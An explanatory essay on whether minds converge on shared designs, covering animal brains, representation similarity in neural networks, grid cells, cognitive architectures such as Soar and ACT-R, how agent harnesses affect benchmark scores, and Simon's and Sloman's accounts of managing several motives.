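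Researchers still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches thinks Puelles was right, Güntürkün thinks the findings are closer to Karten's view, and García-Moreno says both were right. Their answers depend partly on whether they are asking about the circuit or the cells. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* stresses how much vertebrates have kept at the level of cell types, even where their forebrains are laid out very differently.

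The circuit probably evolved at least twice, but from a partly shared stock of inhibitory neurons and genetic controls. Two lineages that start with the same parts are more likely to evolve the same arrangement, even if their niches don't favour it. Suppose this raises the chance of the feature in an unfavourable niche from 10% to 40%. Two appearances would then multiply the odds by only four instead of 64.

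The same caution applies to four features that *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists as possibly necessary for complex cognition in birds: many neurons that combine information, a region that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information, and activity patterns that support working memory. The review treats all four as convergent and therefore hard to replace. But birds and mammals both inherited dopamine-releasing neurons from a common ancestor, so at most their ways of using those neurons evolved separately.

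### Octopuses and honeybees

Humans and octopuses share a much more distant ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Octopuses unscrew jar lids, solve puzzles and carry shells as shields. They have about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in the arms, whereas around 99% of a human's neurons are in the head.

The octopus's body helps explain this arrangement. An arm has no bones and can bend anywhere along its length, so controlling it entirely from the brain would take an enormous number of instructions. Circuits in the arm can handle much of the control. An arm disconnected from the brain still stretches out in the normal way when an experimenter stimulates it. But the arms aren't independent minds, because octopuses can learn to steer a single arm through a maze towards food they can see. The brain can apparently choose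 the goal and leave much of the movement to the arm.

Honeybees show that some abilities need few neurons. A bee has about a million, roughly one for every 86,000 in a human brain, yet it learns the colours and smells of good flowers, finds its way home from several kilometres away, and uses a dance to indicate the direction and distance of food. Bees trained to choose whichever of two colours matches one they have just seen can then match patterns too.

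Bees could succeed at matching tasks without sharing the human concept of sameness. If a neuron responds less strongly to something it has just detected, a bee could fly towards whichever option causes the weaker response. This would work for both colours and patterns. An experiment that only records which option a bee chooses can't distinguish this strategy from a more general idea of sameness.

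Mammals, birds, octopuses and bees all learn from experience, combine information from several senses, retain some of it after the stimulus has gone, and choose between actions. Mammals do this with a layered cortex, birds with clumps of neurons, octopuses partly with networks in their arms, and bees with a brain the size of a sesame seed. Some finer similarities may also have evolved independently. Bees and octopuses both rely on structures packed with very small neurons for learning, the mushroom bodies in bees and the vertical lobe in octopuses. But all these animals inherited neurons, and many of the chemicals they use to communicate, from a common ancestor, so we can't infer from these animals that a mind needs neurons.

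### Do trained networks converge?

Trained networks have no animal ancestors, and researchers can make as many as they can afford. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating pictures and words as projections of the same underlying reality, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either should end up representing that reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that what we perceive is a shadow of something more fundamental.

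A network represents an input as a list of numbers computed from that input. Separately trained networks use these numbers differently, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents as similar. If one network represents a cat as more like a dog than like a lorry, they can check whether another network does too.

One measure of similarity between two models compares nearest neighbours. Researchers take 1,024 images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If the two models have three of the ten in common on average, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

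Another measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities between all the items. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖X<sup>T</sup>Y‖<sup>2</sup> / (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ × ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)

X and Y are tables with a row for each item and a column for each number in a model's representation, shifted so that every column averages zero. X<sup>T</sup> is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two representations are the same apart from rotation and scale.

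Scores on both kinds of measure rose with the size and ability of the models, which seemed to support the hypothesis. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise even when two models have nothing in common. If X and Y are tables of independent random numbers with the same spread, each with n rows and d columns, the expected score is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 rows, it is 0.2 for tables with 256 columns and 0.5 for tables with 1,024 columns. The numbers in a real network are less uniform, which usually makes the effect smaller, but wider models still score higher than their similarity justifies.

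Deeper models can look more similar than shallower ones by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Even if the scores reflect only chance, the highest of 2,304 will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, τ, becomes the new zero:

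calibrated score = max[(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

An observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, and zero if τ is 0.6 or more.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure hardly changed, at about 0.85. In a further analysis, the models matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

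Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of Huh's idea, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. They also report that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. But a correlation of 0.45 suggests that a weak trend may remain, so their result is better evidence that earlier studies exaggerated global convergence than that global convergence is absent.

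Several later papers question whether "local" correctly describes what survives. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour overlap uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA also uses the sizes of the similarities, so part of the contrast may be between relations and exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that researchers have reached different conclusions because they use different criteria of alignment, and they arrange these criteria in a single mathematical structure. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained networks reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends on the data used in the test, and that researchers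 haven't agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same things, a problem that calibration can't solve. For example, a model that sorts photographs by animal and a model that sorts them by background might group the photographs similarly if the cows always stand in fields and the camels in deserts. Researchers could test for this by showing both models a photograph of a cow in a desert. They could also test whether one network can use another's representation by connecting the first layers of one to the last layers of the other, a method called model stitching. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes model stitching as a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable.

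The models are also less independent than they look. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and most use the same basic design, the transformer. Gröger and colleagues tested five families of vision models. Two come from CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and a third learned from images labelled with words. Agreement between these three families and a language model could come partly from the words. The other two, MAE and DINOv2, learned without captions or labels, so they provide a better test. But their training photographs, like the text that language models learn from, still reflect what people chose to record.

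### The dispute over grid cells

A more specific claim of convergence concerns grid cells, neurons that help rats and other mammals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell becomes active at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cueva and Wei reported in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) that something similar appeared in artificial networks trained to do path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements. If networks trained only to do this task developed grid cells, the task might also explain why mammals have them.

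The artificial grid cells resembled the brain's less closely than their name suggests. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) notes that Cueva and Wei's grids were often square instead of hexagonal. A larger network, trained by reinforcement learning, developed units that other researchers thought were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. In another model, the designers themselves divided the network into modules like those in the brain.

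Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete examined such claims in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with a wide range of designs and settings, and most learned to track position without developing grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended on particular choices, especially how the researchers encoded the position that the network had to report. The encoding that worked used target units that were active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these choices might explain the grid cells better than the task does.

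Even the training settings can affect what a network develops. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), a network that navigated by vision alone and had no memory developed hexagonal grids only when it learned in small steps and the researchers strictly limited the size of its corrections. With larger steps, the grids became four-sided. The paper presents the grids as evidence that they encode space efficiently. But a rat's niche has no obvious equivalent of these settings, so the experiment doesn't explain why the rat's grids are hexagonal.

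The 2026 review is more favourable to the idea that grid cells have a function. It finds that efficient coding of position alone can produce hexagonal grids, but their axes don't line up as they do in the brain. Adding path integration lines them up. On this view, grid cells result from the two requirements together. A network that only has to complete the task may not need to code position efficiently, which would explain Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that so many networks do the task without grids.

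The dispute shows why studies of convergence should report the failures. Suppose 1,000 networks learn to track position and 50 of them develop grid cells. A paper that described only those 50 would make grid cells look like the natural solution, even though the other 950 learned the task without them. With results from all 1,000, researchers can check what the 50 have in common and whether animals face the same conditions. They should also decide in advance what counts as a grid cell, and vary the settings that have no counterpart in the niche. Finding grid cells in rats, bats and humans would not replace these checks, since all three are mammals and may have inherited them from a common ancestor.

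### Ability, representation and architecture

Two minds can be alike in what they can do, how they represent things, or how their parts are organised. Minds that are alike in one of these ways often differ in another. Two robot vacuum cleaners with different architectures can clean the same floor, and two networks with the same architecture will have different abilities if one learns chess and the other learns French.

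The evidence for convergence is strongest for abilities. Learning and flexible problem-solving appear in mammals, birds and octopuses, which are too distantly related to have inherited most of these abilities in their present form. The evidence for planning comes mainly from birds and mammals. People chose all the tests, so the tests may have missed abilities that have no human equivalent.

There is evidence that networks trained on human data increasingly represent the same things as similar as they become more capable, but much less evidence that they share a complete picture of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* proposes testing whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge, such as size and competence, also make them more like a human brain. Because language models learn from human writing, a match with a human brain would be weaker evidence of convergence than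 a match with a brain that had no part in producing their training data.

Convergence of architecture is much harder to establish. The sensory circuit shared by birds and mammals is a good candidate, but both groups are vertebrates that began with many of the same parts, so the similarity doesn't show that other minds need the circuit. Engineers' architectures also tend to have similar components, but engineers read one another's work, so their designs may not be independent. Language models have reportedly developed something like a global workspace, a limited store that many processes can use at once, but it is again unclear whether they did so independently and whether the resemblance would remain in a more detailed description.

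Octopuses may be the most useful animals for learning which features a mind needs. The neuroscientist Bradley Colquitt told Quanta Magazine that understanding how octopuses evolved intelligence with such different neural structures might reveal constraints on all animals. Researchers could start by looking for the features proposed for birds, such as sustained activity during working memory, in octopuses that have to remember where food is hidden. If an octopus succeeds without one of these features, that feature isn't necessary for the task. If it has the feature, researchers would still need to find out whether its ancestors had it.

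## Which architectures have engineers built, and how much does architecture matter?

Engineers can write down an architecture and run it, whereas biologists have to infer how a bird's brain is organised. Soar, which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is one of the oldest architectures still in use. It works in short cycles and selects at most one action in each.

### One decision in Soar

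Suppose a Soar program has to measure out two litres using a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap. Its working memory describes the current situation in elements with three parts, an object, an attribute and a value (*CogRec*, 2025). One element might be "five-litre jug, contents, 0". *NL2GenSym* (2025) lists Soar's three long-term memories as procedural memory for if-then rules, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for past experiences.

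*Score* (2023) divides Soar's cycle into five phases:

- **Input.** Sensors report that both jugs are empty, and this goes into working memory.
- **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. A rule about empty jugs proposes two operators, "fill the large jug" and "fill the small jug". An operator is a candidate action, together with the rules that propose, evaluate and apply it.
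- **Decision.** Soar compares its preferences among the operators and selects one. This is the point of choice.
- **Application.** The rules for the selected operator change working memory.
- **Output.** Soar sends any command to the motors.

If the program has no preference between the jugs, Soar reaches an impasse, creates a temporary substate, and runs the same cycle inside it. There the program can try each operator on a copy of the situation. Filling the large jug and pouring from it into the small one leaves two litres. Starting with the small jug takes at least four steps, so the program prefers the large one. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) adds that an impasse also occurs when Soar has no operator to propose or cannot apply the one it has selected.

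Soar saves the result of the substate as a new rule, a process called chunking. The next time the program faces this choice, it picks the large jug at once. Chunking has turned a deliberative process into a reactive one by changing only the contents of procedural memory.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, also matches rules against a small working state. It holds that state in separate buffers for the goal, the latest fact from memory, perception and movement. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* identifies limited access to memory as one of its distinctive features. A fact's activation determines whether ACT-R can retrieve it and how long this takes. Leaving out the effects of context and random noise,

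activation = ln(Σ<sub>j</sub> t<sub>j</sub><sup>−d</sup>)

retrieval time = F × e<sup>−activation</sup>

Here t<sub>j</sub> is the time since the fact's jth use, d is usually 0.5, and F sets the scale. If the program has used a fact only once, t seconds ago, retrieval takes F × √t. Such a fact takes ten times as long to retrieve after 100 seconds as after one second. Anderson and Schooler found the same kind of power function in headlines and email, so ACT-R has a regularity of the human environment built into it.

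### Eighty-four attempts

Soar and ACT-R are two of many cognitive architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that about 300 existed. They studied 84 that had working software, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application, and found that 49 of these were still active.

They sorted the architectures into three types. Symbolic architectures use rules to manipulate explicit symbols, emergent ones resemble networks of neurons, and hybrids combine the two. Symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, while most designs begun after 2000 were hybrids. Some had narrow purposes. ARDIS inspected surfaces, MusiCog composed and interpreted music, and ARCADIA focused on attention. Only a few projects, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly aimed at general intelligence.

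This variety suggests that the requirements of a mind left engineers a lot of freedom, but the evidence is weak. A research project can continue on the strength of a few demonstrations, without facing the selection that kills animals whose architectures don't suit their niches. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also couldn't always tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from a program built on it. For example, Rosie, a Soar program, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks. Two architectures in the survey could therefore appear to share an ability that only one of them provides.

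The survey left out deep learning, on the grounds that its models worked in limited domains and didn't form a unified framework. That was reasonable in 2016, but it excluded the line of research that led to today's most capable systems.

### The Common Model

*A Standard Model of the Mind*, published in 2017 by John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, describes what ACT-R, Soar and Rosenbloom's Sigma have in common. Researchers now call its model the Common Model of Cognition. The model has five components: perception, motor control, working memory, declarative long-term memory for facts and experiences, and procedural long-term memory for what to do.

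Working memory connects the other components. Perception puts information into it, motor control takes commands from it, and declarative memory uses its contents as cues for retrieving facts. Procedural memory matches its rules against working memory and selects one action per cycle. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people.

The model assumes that processes run in parallel within and across the components, but that the agent takes one action at a time. It has no separate planning component, so planning takes many cycles in succession, as when the Soar program compares the jugs. The agent can learn all its long-term knowledge, in small steps and as a by-product of acting. Long-term memories contain symbols with numbers attached, such as how recently the agent used a fact. The model leaves out emotion and metacognition because there was no consensus about them, so it mostly lacks the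 top row of Sloman's grid.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model in a 2021 paper in *NeuroImage*, using brain scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project. The participants had performed seven tasks covering areas such as language, gambling and working memory. The researchers matched each component of the model to a brain region, such as procedural memory to the basal ganglia. They then compared the model with six rival accounts of how activity in one region influences another. The regions formed a hierarchy in three of the rivals and communicated through a central hub in the other three. The Common Model fitted the data far better than every rival, on each task and across all of them.

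This is good evidence about the connections but weaker for the components. The statistical method can compare only models that use the same regions, so all seven started from the Common Model's division into five parts. A different division might have done better. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom also co-authored the test, so a replication by researchers who favour a rival would be valuable.

The agreement between ACT-R, Soar and Sigma is weaker evidence still. Laird and Rosenbloom were both students of Newell at Carnegie Mellon University, where Lebiere developed ACT-R with Anderson. Rosenbloom built Sigma after years of work on Soar. The three architectures share origins, as the brains of birds and mammals do, so they could have a feature in common because Newell favoured it. Agreement with an architecture from a group that had never read Newell would be better evidence of what a mind needs,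 though such a group would be hard to find.

### Rebuilding the parts around a language model

In 2023, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths used these older designs to organise the growing number of agents built on language models. Their framework, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), starts from a similarity between language models and if-then rules. A rule replaces one string of symbols with another, and a language model takes a string and assigns probabilities to what could follow. Both need a separate control process to select the input and determine what happens to the output. Soar's decision cycle does this for rules, and the harness does it for a language model.

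| Part | Soar | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Elements describing the situation | Text and data that the harness keeps for the current task |
| Procedural memory | If-then rules | The model's weights and the harness's code |
| Semantic memory | Facts | Documents and notes that the agent can search |
| Episodic memory | Past situations | Records of earlier actions and results |
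| Choice | Selecting an operator | Proposing an action, sometimes after comparing several |
| Action | Motor commands | Calls to tools, such as a web browser |

An agent of this kind could also measure out two litres. The harness sends the model a description of the jugs, the model proposes filling the large one, and the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. CoALA divides the agent's actions into external ones, such as using a tool, and internal ones, such as retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new.

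The parts match less well than the table suggests. An engineer can read a Soar rule and delete it without affecting the other rules, but can't do that with a fact in a network's weights. Soar also acquires new rules while it works, whereas a language-model agent usually has to store what it learns as notes.

Some later designs combine the old and new systems. *CogRec* uses Soar to recommend products and calls a language model when Soar reaches an impasse. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into Soar rules. More often, engineers write a new harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing the result. The harness can show the model its current plan at every turn, replace old tool outputs with short stubs, and summarise the oldest part of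 the history when space runs out.

### Sloman's conjecture and Sutton's lesson

Sloman conjectured in 1993 that architecture dominates mechanism, meaning that a mind's abilities depend more on its overall organisation than on what implements its parts. If he was right, replacing the rules in a well-organised agent with neural networks should change its abilities less than reorganising it would.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded instead from the history of AI that researchers should build only general methods, mainly search and learning, into their programs and let these methods discover the rest. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that researchers repeatedly built in their own understanding of a problem, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. In 1997, a computer beat the world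 chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, while many researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of chess. Sutton reports the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sloman's claim is about what gives a finished mind its abilities, and Sutton's is about how to produce one, so a mind could depend heavily on its architecture even if training had produced that architecture. The claims do lead to conflicting practical advice, because Sloman's conjecture gives engineers a reason to design an agent's organisation, while Sutton would expect their designs to become obsolete.

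Language-model agents make part of the dispute testable, because researchers can change the harness while keeping the same trained model, or the reverse. The harness is the part of the architecture that engineers can change directly, though training may also create some organisation inside the model.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a coloured grid. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Players earn credit for completing levels, but less if they need more actions than people do. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

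The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It sends earlier turns back to the model as visible text, without the model's private reasoning, and discards the oldest turns when the text gets too long. The model can keep something only by writing it in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and compresses long histories (called compaction) instead of cutting them off.

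ARC Prize tested both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the Adapter was far ahead at every setting. The bottom row is the most surprising, because the Adapter added more than 60 points with reasoning set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Unless the model was still reasoning privately, compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for most of that gain.

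The comparison shows that the weights alone didn't determine Astra's score, but not how much each feature of the Adapter contributed or whether the same features would help in other tasks. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large in all six rows, but it could explain smaller oddities, such as the lower score for "low" than for "none".

It also cannot show whether the model or the harness matters more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so changing the model added about 55 points. Changing Astra's harness added about 37 more, but it could not have added more than 37.3 because the maximum score is 100%.

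The Adapter may also have an advantage because the model has adapted to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness removed a form of memory that Sol had learned to use. An architecture and a mechanism that developed together may work better with each other than either would with a substitute.

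### What the harness has to remember

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) separates the effects of different kinds of memory. In one experiment, a model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later to choose among ten options. With its full history, the model was always right. When the harness kept only recent turns, the model was still always right if it could look the fact up again, but was right only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't. A model from another company showed the same pattern.

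Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one step at a time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. The Standard harness averaged 9 points out of 100. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the average to 63. Removing the instruction to take notes then lowered it to 36, and restoring the model's private reasoning raised it to 72. The ranking of these averages suggests that a good summary can produce much of the improvement, but the sizes of the differences are unreliable. Lencevicius had only one counted run for each game and harness, and on one game two runs with the same harness scored 58 and 18. He had also chosen games on which the Adapter was known to help.

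Coding agents often need less help with memory, because a file remains on the disk after it has left the model's context. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7%, and the harness for 0.3%. Two models' success rates hardly changed between harnesses, while the third's varied by 7.5 points. The harness had a bigger effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. The models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, and more varied harnesses would probably have accounted for more of the variation in success. The study's percentages therefore don't measure how much models and harnesses matter in general.

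Fan and colleagues tested memory directly and found that managing a model's history helped more when the model had less room for text, mostly by preventing it from running out of space. They also gave agents a tool for recovering old outputs that the harness had removed, but the agents rarely used it and did no better with it. That makes sense if the agents could read the file again.

*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) also found that an architecture's value depends on the task. A harness raised the robots' success rate from 3.3% to 34.4% on memory tasks, but only from 16.9% to 23.5% on long tasks. A single figure for how much architecture matters would therefore mean very little.

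### Do better models need less structure?

If Sutton is right, the benefit of a hand-built harness should shrink as models improve. Fan and colleagues found some support for this. Keeping an explicit plan helped weaker models solve more programming tasks, but for stronger ones it mainly reduced the cost. Simple command-line access was enough for models that used it well, while others benefited from ready-made tools.

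In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found the opposite on the harder questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants. He compared a simple loop with two structured harnesses, one that plans before acting and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. The score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models, varied most, from 56% to 84% depending on the harness. GPT-5.5's score varied by only six points. But the simple loop had different tools from the other two, so we can't attribute all of the difference to how each harness organised the work.

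Results from different years are also hard to interpret. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on one coding benchmark, depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point gap between harnesses for Opus 4.5 on a harder benchmark, so the range may have narrowed partly because the first benchmark had become too easy.

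Differences of a few percentage points in benchmark scores may not mean anything. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's success rate by up to 27 points on 15 tasks. When another model repeated an identical test, its score changed by 13 points, a difference of only two tasks.

Extra structure can also make an agent worse. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a model solved 31 of 100 puzzles in a plain loop but 18 in a more elaborate harness. After training in the harness, it solved between 47 and 52, but some of the training just taught it to use the harness. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a harness that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote roughly tripled one model's score compared with a standard harness but lowered the scores of two other models.

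These results count against a simple version of Sloman's conjecture, because the best organisation depends on what implements the parts. But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that each harness had a typical way of failing with either model. Agents in one harness tended to reason badly, while those in another tended to sit idle until time ran out. This is promising but limited evidence, from only two models, that an architecture can shape how an agent fails even when the model has more influence on how often it fails.

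Sutton would advise letting the machines find the structure themselves. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked models to write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with it, and revise it twice. They did this 27 times and tested every version on 20 other games. Some harnesses had near-perfect scores and others scored zero. The two revisions added 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Harnesses that people helped develop had already reached 100% on the public games with some current models.

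The models never kept an earlier version, even when a revision had made things worse. Keeping whichever version did best on the practice games would have produced an average gain of 4.5 points on the other games. Two revisions are also very few compared with the search Sutton has in mind. Models can already discover good architectures for themselves, but in this experiment they couldn't reliably identify which changes were improvements.

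## How does an agent with several motives choose among them?

An animal has only one body with which to find food and water, keep warm and avoid predators, whereas an agent tested on a game gets one task at a time. The animal has several motives (internal states that tend to produce, change or select actions), and the motives often conflict.

Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs with Newell, worked out what a mind needs to manage several motives. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) was partly a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had objected that human thinking is bound up with emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and seemed to pursue a single goal.

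### Ending, queuing and interrupting goals

Simon assumed that a person can attend to only a few things at once, has many needs, and lives in a partly unpredictable world. Such a person first needs ways to stop pursuing a goal, or their first goal would occupy them indefinitely. Simon lists four ways, which can be illustrated by someone looking for a flat. They may find one with everything they wanted (achievement), settle for one that is good enough (satisficing), take the best so far when the month runs out (impatience), or give up after visiting every flat on the list (discouragement).

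If each goal eventually ends, an agent can keep new goals in a queue. This works only if the goals take up a small part of the available time and each arises early enough. For example, if an animal may need five hours to find food and its other activities last up to three hours, it has to add finding food to the queue while it still has at least eight hours of reserves. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, the animal can instead set aside a fixed part of each day.

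One goal can also include conditions that come from other motives, so a mind that pursues one goal at a time can still serve several motives. Simon describes a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef that he has bought legally. We could describe his goal as satisfying his hunger or as dining in his dinner jacket, since he will accept only a dinner that meets both conditions.

A queue is too slow for urgent needs. If a hawk appears, the bird will be dead before escaping reaches the front of the queue. Simon concludes that the mind also needs an interruption mechanism, which monitors for urgent needs during the main activity and can set that activity aside. The agent may return to the activity later or abandon it. Simon gives three sources of interruption: events in the environment, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories, as when someone on a train remembers that they left the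 oven on.

### Is interruption the same as emotion?

Simon identified the interruption mechanism with emotion because the two often occur together. A sudden loud noise, for example, interrupts what a person is doing, speeds up their heart and makes them feel afraid. He thought the interruption in the brain caused the bodily changes, not the reverse. He cited experiments in which animals still behaved emotionally after losing many of the connections between the brain and the nerves that control the heart and other organs.

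The theory explains why emotion often fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to deal with the road. A skilled cyclist has a single routine for talking and balancing together, so the road causes fewer interruptions and less alarm. Simon also used the theory to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional. They are the most active and unpredictable part of our environment, and they matter most to us.

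But Simon acknowledged that learning can increase emotion as well as reduce it. A child who learns to notice disapproval in a face has acquired a new source of interruption, while an experienced salesman can predict his customers and finds them less stressful. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger, so it is consistent with people becoming either more or less emotional in company. Simon also excluded intense aesthetic emotion, such as the feeling music can produce, because it doesn't come from an interruption. And many interruptions involve little emotion, as when someone stops reading to answer the door.

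Simon's argument that an agent needs interruption is much stronger than his claim that emotion provides it. Any agent with limited attention needs a way to interrupt what it is doing if its world contains dangers that can't wait. Whether human emotions serve this purpose depends on facts about people, and interruption seems to explain fear and surprise better than contentment or long-lasting sadness.

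### Importance, urgency and insistence

An agent that stopped for every new motive would never finish anything. But stopping to decide whether each motive deserved attention would itself be an interruption. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) addresses this problem by distinguishing three quantities.

The *importance* of a goal is how much it matters, either in itself or as a means to something else. A means to a very important end may have little importance if other means would do as well. *Urgency* is about time. Someone trying to catch a train has a fixed deadline, while a student who loses five marks for each day an essay is late faces a gradual loss. Urgency can also rise and fall with the season, as it does for planting seeds.

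*Insistence* is a motive's power to attract attention. The agent estimates insistence quickly from rough signs of importance and urgency, before thinking about the motive itself. The urge to avoid a wasp at a picnic is insistent but seldom important. A mole that has slowly changed colour may be important and urgent, yet the person who has it may not think about it for months.

A filter blocks any motive whose insistence is below a threshold, and the threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important and urgent. If a motive gets through, the agent can properly assess its importance, urgency and cost, and whether the present situation makes it unusually easy to achieve. Deliberation takes time, so the agent also has to decide what to think about first. Beaudoin and Sloman call this deliberation scheduling and distinguish it from deciding the order in which to act.

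Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, turned a similar idea into a formula and tested it in a simulated warehouse agent. Each goal has an alarm whose intensity rises in a straight line from i<sub>0</sub> at time t<sub>0</sub>, the earliest sensible moment to act, to i<sub>max</sub> at time t<sub>max</sub>, the last moment at which the agent can start and still finish by the deadline:

intensity(t) = i<sub>0</sub> + (i<sub>max</sub> − i<sub>0</sub>) × (t − t<sub>0</sub>) / (t<sub>max</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>)

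Suppose an order is due at 5 p.m. and needs two hours' work, so t<sub>max</sub> is 3 p.m. If the alarm's intensity rises steadily from 1 at 9 a.m. to 7 at 3 p.m., an agent with a threshold of 4 will consider the order at noon. A busier agent with a threshold of 6 will leave it until 2 p.m., and one with a threshold of 8 will never consider it. The agent also allows for its other commitments. If these will take two hours, it evaluates the alarm as though it were two hours later, so an agent with a threshold of 4 will consider the order at 10 a.m.

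### The robot nursemaid

Beaudoin and Sloman wanted to design an agent that needed all these abilities, so they imagined a nursemaid in charge of robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge, fall ill, or become violent when too many are in one place. Simple robot nannies watch the babies and send the nursemaid signals. Each signal has an intensity, which is the basis for its insistence. She sends back instructions, but she can't attend to every signal, and the babies keep moving while she thinks.

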